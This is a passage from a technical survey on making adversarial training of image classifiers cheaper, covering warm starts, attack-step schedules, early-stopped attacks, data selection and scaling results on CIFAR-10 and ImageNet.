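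Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, arrived at a similar method, which takes one step per epoch from the previous epoch's adversarial image and returns to the original image after a fixed number of epochs. On CIFAR-10 each step was ε/2 and the reset came every ten epochs, so a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge of the budget in the second epoch and stays there for the other eight. With steps of ε/10 and the same reset, the same pixel would use only 55% of the budget on average, which is why the group chose a reset period several times longer than the attack needs to reach the edge.

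Their network had 43.69% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 46.77% after training with seven fresh steps and 38.68% after "free" training. The "free" result comes from the group's own implementation and is far below what other researchers obtained with that method, so the five-point lead over it is weak evidence for their method. The timings are more informative. Training took 7.4 hours, compared with 30.9 hours with seven steps. The ratio is 4.2, close to the 4 expected from the number of passes. Training took 3% longer than "free" training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to saving and restoring information between epochs.

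### Warm starts against random starts

A warm start helps most when the attack takes a single short step. With ε = 8, a step size of 4 and a gradient whose sign never changes, only a quarter of random starts reach the edge of the budget. A perturbation that starts at zero and is carried over between epochs reaches the edge by the second epoch and stays there.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, studied whether a better start also prevents catastrophic overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM collapsed at epoch 20, and a random start only postponed the collapse until after epoch 70. PGD-2 survived all 110 epochs. They regard PGD-2 as FGSM from a start that is already adversarial, and stored perturbations supply such a start without an extra pass. They tried three sources for it and measured AutoAttack accuracy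 at the best epoch and at the last:

| Start of the single step | Clean accuracy (best epoch) | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous batch's perturbations | 83.15% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Same image's perturbation, previous epoch | 82.75% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| Momentum over all earlier epochs | 81.72% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

None of the three collapsed, and each run took 73 minutes. For comparison, Sriramanan and colleagues measured 43.12% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained from random starts. Part of the gain probably comes from a penalty that Jia and colleagues added to the training loss to discourage the network from giving different predictions at the starting point and the final adversarial image.

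Perturbations made for other images did almost as well as perturbations made for the same image. ATTA, by contrast, lost more than eight points when its stored perturbations were out of place, and step size may explain the difference. ATTA's single step covers about half the budget. If a misplaced start puts a pixel at −8 when the worst value is +8, the step brings it only to about −4. Single-step methods usually take steps at least as long as the budget, which bring the same pixel to 0 or beyond, so a bad start does less harm.

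The momentum version keeps a running sum of each image's gradient signs, multiplies it by a decay factor every epoch, and uses the sign of that sum to build the next starting point, so one unusual gradient cannot reverse the stored direction. It has to store both the sum and the starting point for every image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) instead blends perturbations from one batch to the next, which requires storage for only one batch.

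### When a stored perturbation goes stale

A stored perturbation stops being useful, and can be worse than starting from the clean image, when the network, the image or the goal of the attack changes too much between epochs. Suppose a pixel's perturbation is at +8 when its gradient turns negative and stays negative. With one step of 4 per epoch, the perturbation takes four epochs to reach −8. In the first of these epochs, the network trains on a perturbation of +4, which now lowers the loss, whereas an attack that started from the clean image would have reached −4.

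The weights change fastest early in training, and Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations from those epochs were of little use later. ATTA therefore discards every stored perturbation after ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and restarts from a small random one. On MNIST it never resets. The drawback of each reset is that one-step ATTA then trains for an epoch on perturbations of about half the budget.

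In TRADES the attack's goal also changes, because it depends on the model's prediction for the clean image, which shifts with every weight update. Zheng and colleagues replaced this goal with the ordinary loss on the correct label, which stays the same, and robust accuracy with one-step ATTA rose from 52.08% to 54.50%.

Momentum can accumulate too much history. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that momentum gradually moves the adversarial images further from the clean ones and can reduce clean accuracy, even with periodic resets. Consistent with this, the momentum version had the lowest clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' three versions. The 2024 paper also argues that momentum lowers the risk of a collapse but cannot restore training after one.

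### One adversary for all batches

Storing a separate perturbation for every example takes space that grows with the data set, which rules it out for the huge text collections used to train language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one set of adversarial variables for the whole run. Its aim is interpretability, not robustness. The method splits the weight matrices of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into thousands of simple pieces, and trains them so that only a few matter for any given text. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output unchanged. The adversary searches for the combination of full and partial removals that changes the output most.

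Each adversarial variable belongs to a position in the batch, not to a particular text. With 64 texts of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) per batch and 38,912 pieces, that makes about 1.3 billion variables, however much text the training uses. The adversary updates them with the Adam optimiser three times per batch, twice before the training step and once using the gradient from the training step itself, as in "free" training. Each update moves a variable by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, or about 0.03 per batch, so the adversary depends heavily on what it has accumulated over earlier batches. For evaluation with a fresh adversary, the group recommends that the number of steps times the learning rate come to about 2.

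Carrying the variables over to unrelated texts suits this purpose better than it suits image attacks. The group wants the adversary to find faults that appear across many texts, and an adversary that tuned its removals to a single text could instead exploit random interference between the pieces. Ideally the adversary would use the same variables for the entire data set, but that would take too much computation.

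Bushnaq and colleagues call the persistent adversary "more computationally efficient, but not principled". It might get stuck at a local maximum during training, and the adversarial loss would then stop revealing faults in the decomposition. For evaluation, they therefore start with new adversarial variables on every batch and update them for more steps than in training.

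## Should every image and every epoch get the same number of steps?

Standard PGD training gives every image the same K attack steps in every epoch, although some of those steps do little. Early in training, the weights change so fast that adversarial images soon go out of date, and the network misclassifies some images before any attack. Several methods therefore use fewer steps in the early epochs or on some of the images. This can save forward and backward passes without reducing accuracy. But training with a weaker attack tends to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, and the drop in robust accuracy may not show up if the test attack is weak.

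### Fewer steps in the early epochs

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, raise K as training proceeds. Their attack starts at the original image and takes k steps of size ε/k, so every version of it can just reach the edge of the budget. The rule is:

1. Train on clean images, with no attack steps.
2. After each epoch, measure the share of validation images that withstand every attack from zero steps up to the current number.
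3. When this share has not improved for 10 epochs, restore the weights from the best epoch and add one attack step.
4. Continue until the attack reaches its maximum length.

If the attack goes from zero to seven steps in equally long stages, it averages 3.5 steps, and training takes 4.5 passes per update instead of 8. Cai and colleagues report that this cut training time substantially but did not raise robustness, because the network lost its robustness to the weaker attacks. They therefore mixed the batches. In the seven-step stage, for example, each batch contains equal shares of images attacked with zero to seven steps. Mixing lowers the average over the whole run to 1.75 steps, or 2.75 passes per update. However, their code trains for 300 epochs, against 200 for Mądry and colleagues, so the total saving in passes is closer to half than to two thirds.

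With mixed batches and every pixel value rounded to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network, they reported 69.27% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.18% for ordinary PGD training. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can mask gradients, and earlier researchers had already broken defences that relied on rounding alone. A later test measured the method's accuracy at 46.06% under PGD-20, so the curriculum itself probably contributed little to the reported gain.

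Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, and they schedule the stationary condition (FOSC) instead. Its value c falls towards zero as an attack converges. In epoch t, the attack on an image stops once c is no greater than

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\ 0\Big)$$

where c<sub>max</sub> is roughly the average value for FGSM examples and T′ is an epoch shortly before the end of training. If c<sub>max</sub> were 0.5 and T′ were 100, the threshold would be 0.25 at epoch 50. After epoch T′ it is zero, so nearly every attack runs for its full length. The saving therefore comes from earlier epochs. It is also smaller than the step count suggests, because checking c requires the gradient at the current point. An attack that stops after three steps has computed four gradients.

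The evidence for this schedule comes from an experiment in which the group trained one network with PGD-10 for all 120 epochs and another with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD-10 for the rest. The second network was more robust, and late in training over 35% of its adversarial images had c below 0.1, compared with under 30% for the first. Using FGSM for 20 epochs saves 180 of 1,320 passes per image, or 14%.

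### Standard training first

Gupta and colleagues train only on clean images until the training loss levels off, then switch to PGD-10. They consider the loss level when it comes within a set percentage of its average over a fixed number of preceding epochs. They tuned both the percentage and the number of epochs by hand.

The table compares this delayed start with using PGD-10 from the beginning of training, both on CIFAR-10. Full runs last 155 epochs. Shortened runs end soon after the first learning-rate cut, when the loss on clean test images stops changing much.

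| Network | Schedule | Hours, PGD throughout | Hours, delayed start | PGD-100, PGD throughout | PGD-100, delayed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Full | 14.7 | 7.8 | 46.5% | 47.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | Shortened | 10.9 | 4.1 | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Full | 6.8 | 3.7 | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Shortened | 5.0 | 1.8 | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Full | 2.5 | 1.6 | 35.0% | 38.8% |
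| ResNet-18 | Shortened | 1.9 | 0.9 | 39.6% | 39.9% |

The method consistently saves a lot of training time, but it does not consistently make models much more robust. ResNet-18 gains 3.8 points of robustness on the full schedule but only 0.3 when both runs stop early, which suggests that the delayed start helped mostly by reducing late overfitting. Clean accuracy rises or falls by about a point, so the method does not simply trade robustness for clean accuracy.

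The timings also show when the switch happened. On the WRN-28-10, an epoch of standard training took 0.85 minutes and an epoch of PGD-10 took 5.7, so a run of 7.8 hours must have contained about 86 standard epochs. The shortened run then had about 30 epochs with an attack. It used roughly 416 passes per image in total, compared with 1,265 for the shortened PGD run.

That is a real saving over a long schedule, but a short schedule saves as much on its own. Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD-7 run took 320 passes per image, and its smaller network was about as robust. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved their schedule, the saving from a delayed start fell from 47% to 28%.

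Networks that switched too late, after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, ended with lower clean and robust accuracy, probably because the smaller updates could no longer change them enough. On MNIST the method saved only 14%.

### A growing budget with two steps

A schedule can also vary the perturbation budget ε while K stays the same. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) starts from TRADES-AWP, a version of TRADES that perturbs the weights as well as the images, and cuts its attack from ten steps to two. For plain TRADES, that reduces the passes per update from 12 to 4. With a fixed budget, the cut lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and robustness fell further towards the end of training. Raising ε linearly over the run, lowering the learning rate smoothly and averaging the weights made two-step training much more stable and improved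 its results.

This fits the local linearity account. Two steps are nearly enough when the budget is small, and training has had many epochs to smooth the loss by the time the budget reaches its full size.

### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

The schedules above treat all images in an epoch alike or, with FOSC, stop each attack when it has nearly converged. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop it when it has fooled the network. They call the result friendly adversarial training, and its attack PGD-K-τ. For each image, the attack does the following:

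1. Start at the original image with a counter set to τ.
2. Run the network on the current image. If the prediction is wrong and the counter is zero, stop.
3. If the prediction is wrong and the counter is above zero, lower the counter by one.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step, and return to line 2 until the attack has taken K steps.

Suppose K = 10 and τ = 1, and the network first misclassifies an image after the third step. The attack takes a fourth step and stops if the prediction is still wrong. If the fourth step restores the correct prediction, the attack continues until the network misclassifies the image again. With τ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies gets no attack steps. With τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD-K.

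An image on which the attack first succeeds after s steps usually takes s + τ steps, up to a maximum of K, and an image that resists takes all K. The average therefore depends on how robust the network is. For example, if K = 10 and the network misclassifies 15% of training images before any attack and another 35% after three steps, while the remaining 50% resist all ten, the attack averages 6.05 steps with τ = 0 and 7.55 with τ = 3. Counting the weight update, this makes 7.05 or 8.55 passes per image instead of 11, which is 36% or 22% fewer. Code achieves this reduction only if it removes finished images from the batch.

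In their measurements on three networks, the average step count stayed below K and was lower for smaller τ. It rose during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate fell and the networks became more robust. The saving therefore shrinks as a network becomes more robust. If a network resists attacks on a fraction r of its training images, the average is at least rK.

The group varied τ from 0 to 10 on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, with K = 10, a step size of 0.007 and five runs per setting. Robust accuracy rose with τ at first and levelled off around τ = 2, while clean accuracy kept falling. They tested with FGSM, PGD of up to 100 steps and the margin-loss attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W). They recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3.

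They argue that a full attack pushes many images so far past the decision boundary that the images mix with those of other classes, which makes training too hard. They plotted the activations of an intermediate layer for two CIFAR-10 classes and found that PGD-20 mixed the classes heavily, while an attack with τ = 0 barely did. Larger budgets should make the mixing worse, and the robust accuracy of ResNet-18s trained with ordinary PGD did drop sharply once the training budget exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255. Networks trained with small τ held up better.

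The group compared its method with both curricula on a WRN-32-10. All the networks in the table faced test attacks at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum in K (Cai and colleagues) | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| FOSC schedule (Wang, Ma and colleagues) | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Early-stopped, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
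| Early-stopped, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

The FOSC schedule leads ordinary PGD by 2.9 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.5 under C&W, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower. Most of the PGD-20 gain therefore comes from trading clean accuracy for robustness or from PGD-20 being the weaker test. Early stopping at 8/255 looks better, with two more points of clean accuracy at equal robustness. But the first row repeats the clean and PGD-20 figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so the table compares new training recipes with an old one.

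### Attacking only some of the images

A method can also skip the attack on some images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch with PGD-10. The training loss adds the average loss on the attacked images to a weighted average loss on the whole clean batch.

Their main rule uses the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Each image's chance of selection is proportional to 1/|margin|, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a batch of four images with margins of 0.1, 1, 5 and −5, the first gets about 88% of the weight and the last two get under 2% each. Images close to the decision boundary are therefore selected most often, and images the network classifies confidently, whether correctly or not, are rarely selected. In the first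 two epochs, when margins mean little, images are selected at random.

A second rule favours images whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. It needs a separate weight gradient for every image, which an ordinary backward pass does not provide.

| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on every image | 78.73% | 38.02% |
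| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |

In both columns, margin selection beats running PGD on every image, but the baselines are weak. Other ResNet-18s trained with PGD-10 keep about 50% accuracy under PGD-100, and standard networks normally fall to zero accuracy under PGD. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, although attacking fewer images usually raises it. The networks may not have trained long enough, or results may vary a lot between runs. The experimental setup lists AutoAttack, but the tables report only PGD-40.

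The saving is also smaller than expected from the pass count. Attacking a quarter of the images takes an average of 2.5 passes per image, and the two parts of the loss take another 1.25. The total of 3.75 is about a third of the 11 passes for full PGD-10, before any extra forward computation to find the margins. Measured training time fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, or 22%, though Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. Work that does not shrink with the number of passes may explain part of the shortfall.

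Margin selection and early stopping distribute steps in opposite ways. Early stopping gives the fewest steps to images near the decision boundary, because the attack succeeds on them quickly, and the most to images that are hard to attack. Margin selection attacks mainly the images near the boundary and leaves most of the others clean. None of these studies tested both rules under the same training recipe.

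### Early stopping under a stronger test

Pang and colleagues re-ran early-stopped attacks with the same training settings as their PGD-10 baseline, and tested the models with both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs, such as 40 and 70, following Zhang, Xu and colleagues' suggestion to increase it during training.

| Network | Epochs at which τ rises | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
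|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None (ordinary PGD-10) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| WRN-34-10 | None (ordinary PGD-10) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
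| WRN-34-10 | 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

Early stopping adds 2 to 4 points of clean accuracy but lowers robustness by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. PGD-10 understates this loss, showing a drop of only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The published TRADES models give a milder result. Under PGD-20, a WRN-34-10 trained with early-stopped TRADES at 16/255 averaged 57.12%, against 56.61% for ordinary TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the released early-stopped model scores 53.51% and the original TRADES model 53.08%, though the original was attacked with a budget about 1% smaller. The lead of roughly half a point therefore holds under the stronger attack. But when Pang and colleagues retrained ordinary TRADES and changed only the weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005, it reached 53.94% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs.

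Pang and colleagues also tested a warm-up that raises ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy in every case, by at most 0.5 points on either network, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.7 points. The warm-up does not reduce computation by itself, because the attack still takes ten steps. Gradually increasing ε helped two-step training because the shorter attack needed a smoother loss, but ten-step training does not have this problem. They did not re-run the curriculum in K, the FOSC schedule or the delayed start.

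Using fewer attack steps on every image produces a similar tradeoff with fewer passes. When Gowal and colleagues cut K from ten to two, clean accuracy rose by about 3 points and robustness fell by about 3, close to the effect of early stopping on the WRN-34-10. Two-step training needs three passes per update, whereas early-stopped PGD-10 needs at least six once the network resists attacks on half of its training images.

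## Is a large compute budget best spent on more steps?

Taking fewer attack steps frees compute for more epochs, a larger network or more training images. On ImageNet, researchers have mostly used it that way.

### Step counts on ImageNet

Some of the first robust training on ImageNet, in 2018 and 2019, used clusters of 53 and 128 GPUs. Qin and colleagues' baseline uses a 30-step attack, which takes 31 passes per update, compared with one in standard training. Strong later models use one to three steps, which take two to four passes per update.

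The table combines a list by Zhao and colleagues with one from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Where the lists differ, the figure from Wang, Li and colleagues comes first. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and the figures for the larger models come from AutoAttack on 5,000 test images. ViT, XCiT and Swin are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

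| Model | Weights (millions) | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 1 | 100 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| ViT-S | 22 | 1 | 100 | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 1 | 110 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 1 | 110 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | 3 | 100 | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 3 | 100 | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 2 | 300 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
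| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 3 or 2 | 300 or 50 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 3 | 300 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 89 | 3 or 2 | 250 or 50 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 3 | 300 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 198 | 3 | 100 or 250 | 78.2% | 59.4% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 3 | 300 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | 2, then 3 | about 4, on 1.3 billion images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

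The number of steps explains little of the ranking. A ConvNeXt-T trained with one step is 6 points more robust than a Wide-ResNet that has more than twice as many weights and was trained with three. The three-step models range from 38% to 60% in robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that even minor changes to the architecture and training recipe matter a great deal. Their most notable change was ConvStem, a short stack of convolutions that replaces the layer that cuts the image into patches. Test resolution matters too. The ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem reaches 59.4% on 320-pixel images but 57.7% on 224-pixel ones.

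These models have stayed in use. In February 2025, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, their smaller versions and three models built on their weights were all among the top 24 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports this ranking and uses both large networks. Its AutoAttack accuracy for ConvNeXt-L is 60.1%, 1.6 points higher than in the table, but the figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, and sampling error would produce a difference of about that size.

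### Why two or three steps can be enough

A smaller perturbation budget ε makes the attack easier. Suppose the loss rises along the attack direction by gδ − cδ²/2, where g is the slope at the original image and c is the curvature. At distance ε, the linear approximation predicts a rise of gε and is wrong by cε²/2. The error is a fraction cε/(2g) of the predicted rise, so halving ε from 8/255 to 4/255 halves that fraction. The attack also has less distance to cover. At ε = 4/255, three steps of 4/255 total 12/255, or 1.5 times the full width of the allowed range.

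The larger size of ImageNet images weakens this argument. A 224×224 image has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If every value moves by the full budget, the perturbation's Euclidean length is about 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, so the loss has a longer distance over which to curve.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) provide direct evidence in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*. They trained a ViT-B/16 on both clean and attacked images, with a separate learned input for each kind, and tested it with a 40-step attack at 4/255.

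| Training attack | Steps | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 3 | 81.31% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 3 | 81.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 4 | 83.56% | 49.87% |
| PGD-5 | 5 | 7 | 83.60% | 50.27% |

The second step prevents a total collapse, while the next three add 0.4 points and increase computation by a factor of 1.75. Training the same network with two steps on only attacked images gave 54.15% accuracy under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. The paper reported this as a new record for ImageNet at the time.

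One-step training does not always fail at this budget, as the first four models in the larger table show. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with one step throughout, and it reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD-20. The recipes differ in too many ways to identify what caused the collapse in Rebuffi and colleagues' runs.

### Training on web-scale data

Wang, Li and colleagues call their method AdvXL. It spends few passes on each image so that it can train very large networks on very large data sets:

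1. Pre-train on small images, 112 or 84 pixels wide, with one or two attack steps.
2. Fine-tune on a much smaller number of 224-pixel images with three steps.
3. For the final models, fine-tune briefly on 336-pixel images.

Pictures from the web usually come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the image network to match each picture to its caption. A separate text network, which stays fixed, converts the caption to a vector. The attack changes the picture to raise the matching loss. Because the text network is fixed, each attack step needs a pass through only the image network.

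The group varied the number of attack steps in one training stage at a time for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They kept the other stage at its default, which was one step for pre-training and three for fine-tuning.

| Stage varied | Attack steps | Step size | Passes per image in that stage | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 | 4/255 | 2 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pre-training | 2 | 3/255 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
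| Pre-training | 3 | 3/255 | 4 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 4/255 | 2 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 4/255 | 3 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 4/255 | 4 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Using more attack steps in pre-training did not improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy. In fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Image size had a much larger effect on robustness. Before fine-tuning, the network had 39.3% robust accuracy on 224-pixel images, and one-step fine-tuning at that size raised this to 50.6%. The larger images therefore account for most of the 13-point gain from three-step fine-tuning, and the two extra attack steps account for about 2 points.

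The group then scaled up the network, the data set and the training schedule, but barely changed the number of attack steps. Pre-training used two steps for the ViT-H/14 and one for the smaller networks. The table gives computation relative to the first row.

| Network | Largest data set | Pre-training images | Computation | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
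| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

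ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, ten times as many as the usual version. For the ViT-L/16, switching to it added 1.4 points of robustness without extra computation. With ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H took more than three times the computation and added only 0.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet alone also gave diminishing returns in the group's early experiments. Larger networks and longer schedules seem worthwhile only when there are enough different images.

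The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with a billion weights, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record for ImageNet in 2024. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as the three-step Swin-L, and it scored 11.4 points higher. The ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% with the same final recipe and less than two thirds of the computation. The 1.2-point difference between the two ViTs is about twice the sampling error of either figure, because the test used 5,000 images.

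Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on the same number of images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Most of the reduction comes from using smaller images. An 84-pixel image has a sixteenth as many pixels as a 336-pixel one, while cutting the attack from three steps to two removes only one pass in four. Compared with training on 224-pixel images, the reduction would be closer to ninefold.

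### Scaling studies on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks and varied the number of attack steps directly, using 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10. They also varied:

- the network, from a WRN-28-10 with 36 million weights to a WRN-70-16 with 266 million;
- the loss (standard adversarial training or TRADES) and the activation function;
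- the schedule, either 100 epochs or 400 with weight averaging;
- the data, with or without a million synthetic images.

They sorted the runs into 19 bins by computation, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times C^{\,0.01}$$

where C is the training computation. The constant depends on the unit of C, so the exponent is the informative part. Doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by 2<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.007, which is 0.4 points for a network at 60%. Because the group gives the exponent to only one significant digit, the true fitted gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Electricity use, in contrast, grew almost in proportion to computation.

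The group concludes that extra computation helps adversarial training much less than standard training. The figures for standard training come from earlier work, not from matching runs. The fit also combines every use of computation, so it does not isolate the effect of steps. The best evidence on steps is a second model that predicts a network's robustness from its settings. The group identified synthetic data, the loss function and the number of weights as the most important settings, but not the number of steps. Such rankings show which settings help prediction across this mix of runs, not how many points an extra step adds.

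The study also illustrates how much the rest of the recipe matters. The group copied a published setup that had reached 63.58% under AutoAttack and got only 59.92%, despite careful checks. It ran each setting once because repeats would have taken too long. One of the longest runs, with 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES, took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept the attack at ten steps of 2/255 and asked how to divide computation between network size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack as

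$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Lower-quality synthetic images raise both B and E.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so for a fixed budget C, a larger network means fewer images. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in D. This gives

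$$N^*\propto C^{\,q/(p+q)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}$$

With good synthetic images, the exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for data set size, so each doubling of computation should go towards a network about 1.39 times as large and a data set about 1.43 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go to the network.

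The prediction held up in a test. The previous best method had used a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights and reached 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. With more computation, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%, the CIFAR-10 record at the time, with 93.68% clean accuracy. This run took more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Although CIFAR-10 images are tiny, that is roughly as much computation as the ImageNet record needed. Wang, Li and colleagues put their ViT-g/14 run at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, although the two groups count operations differently.

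The number of steps affects this law through the constant 7,822. Bartoldson and colleagues count each attack step as two forward computations and the rest of a TRADES update as seven, so a ten-step update takes 27, nine times as many as standard training. A two-step update would take 11. The same compute budget would then allow N × D to be 2.5 times as large, enough for a network 1.5 times as large trained on 1.6 times as many images. It is unknown whether that would make up for the weaker attack, because the study did not vary the number of steps.

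The fitted law also predicts that, even with perfect synthetic data, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this ceiling would take around 10<sup>30</sup> operations. The group traced the ceiling to the attack. Three of its members, along with GPT-4, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and the group judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy came to 90.46%. The sample of people is tiny, but the result suggests a limit on what stronger training attacks can achieve. In preliminary tests, training attacks also produced invalid images, and a network gains nothing from learning the wrong label.

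### What 3.7 times the computation buys

Going from two attack steps to ten takes 3.7 times as many passes. The table compares the gain from this change in Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with other uses of extra computation. The ImageNet rows come from Wang, Li and colleagues, and the totals for their step changes include both training stages and account for the smaller images used in pre-training.

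| Change | Data and budget | Computation multiplied by | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.7 | +3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2 to 10 steps, with extra data | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.7 | +4.5 | −1.4 |
| Extra data, at 2 steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 | +6.2 | +4.5 |
| 1 to 3 steps in pre-training | ImageNet, 4/255 | about 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 1 to 3 steps in fine-tuning | ImageNet, 4/255 | about 1.4 | +1.9 | −2.0 |
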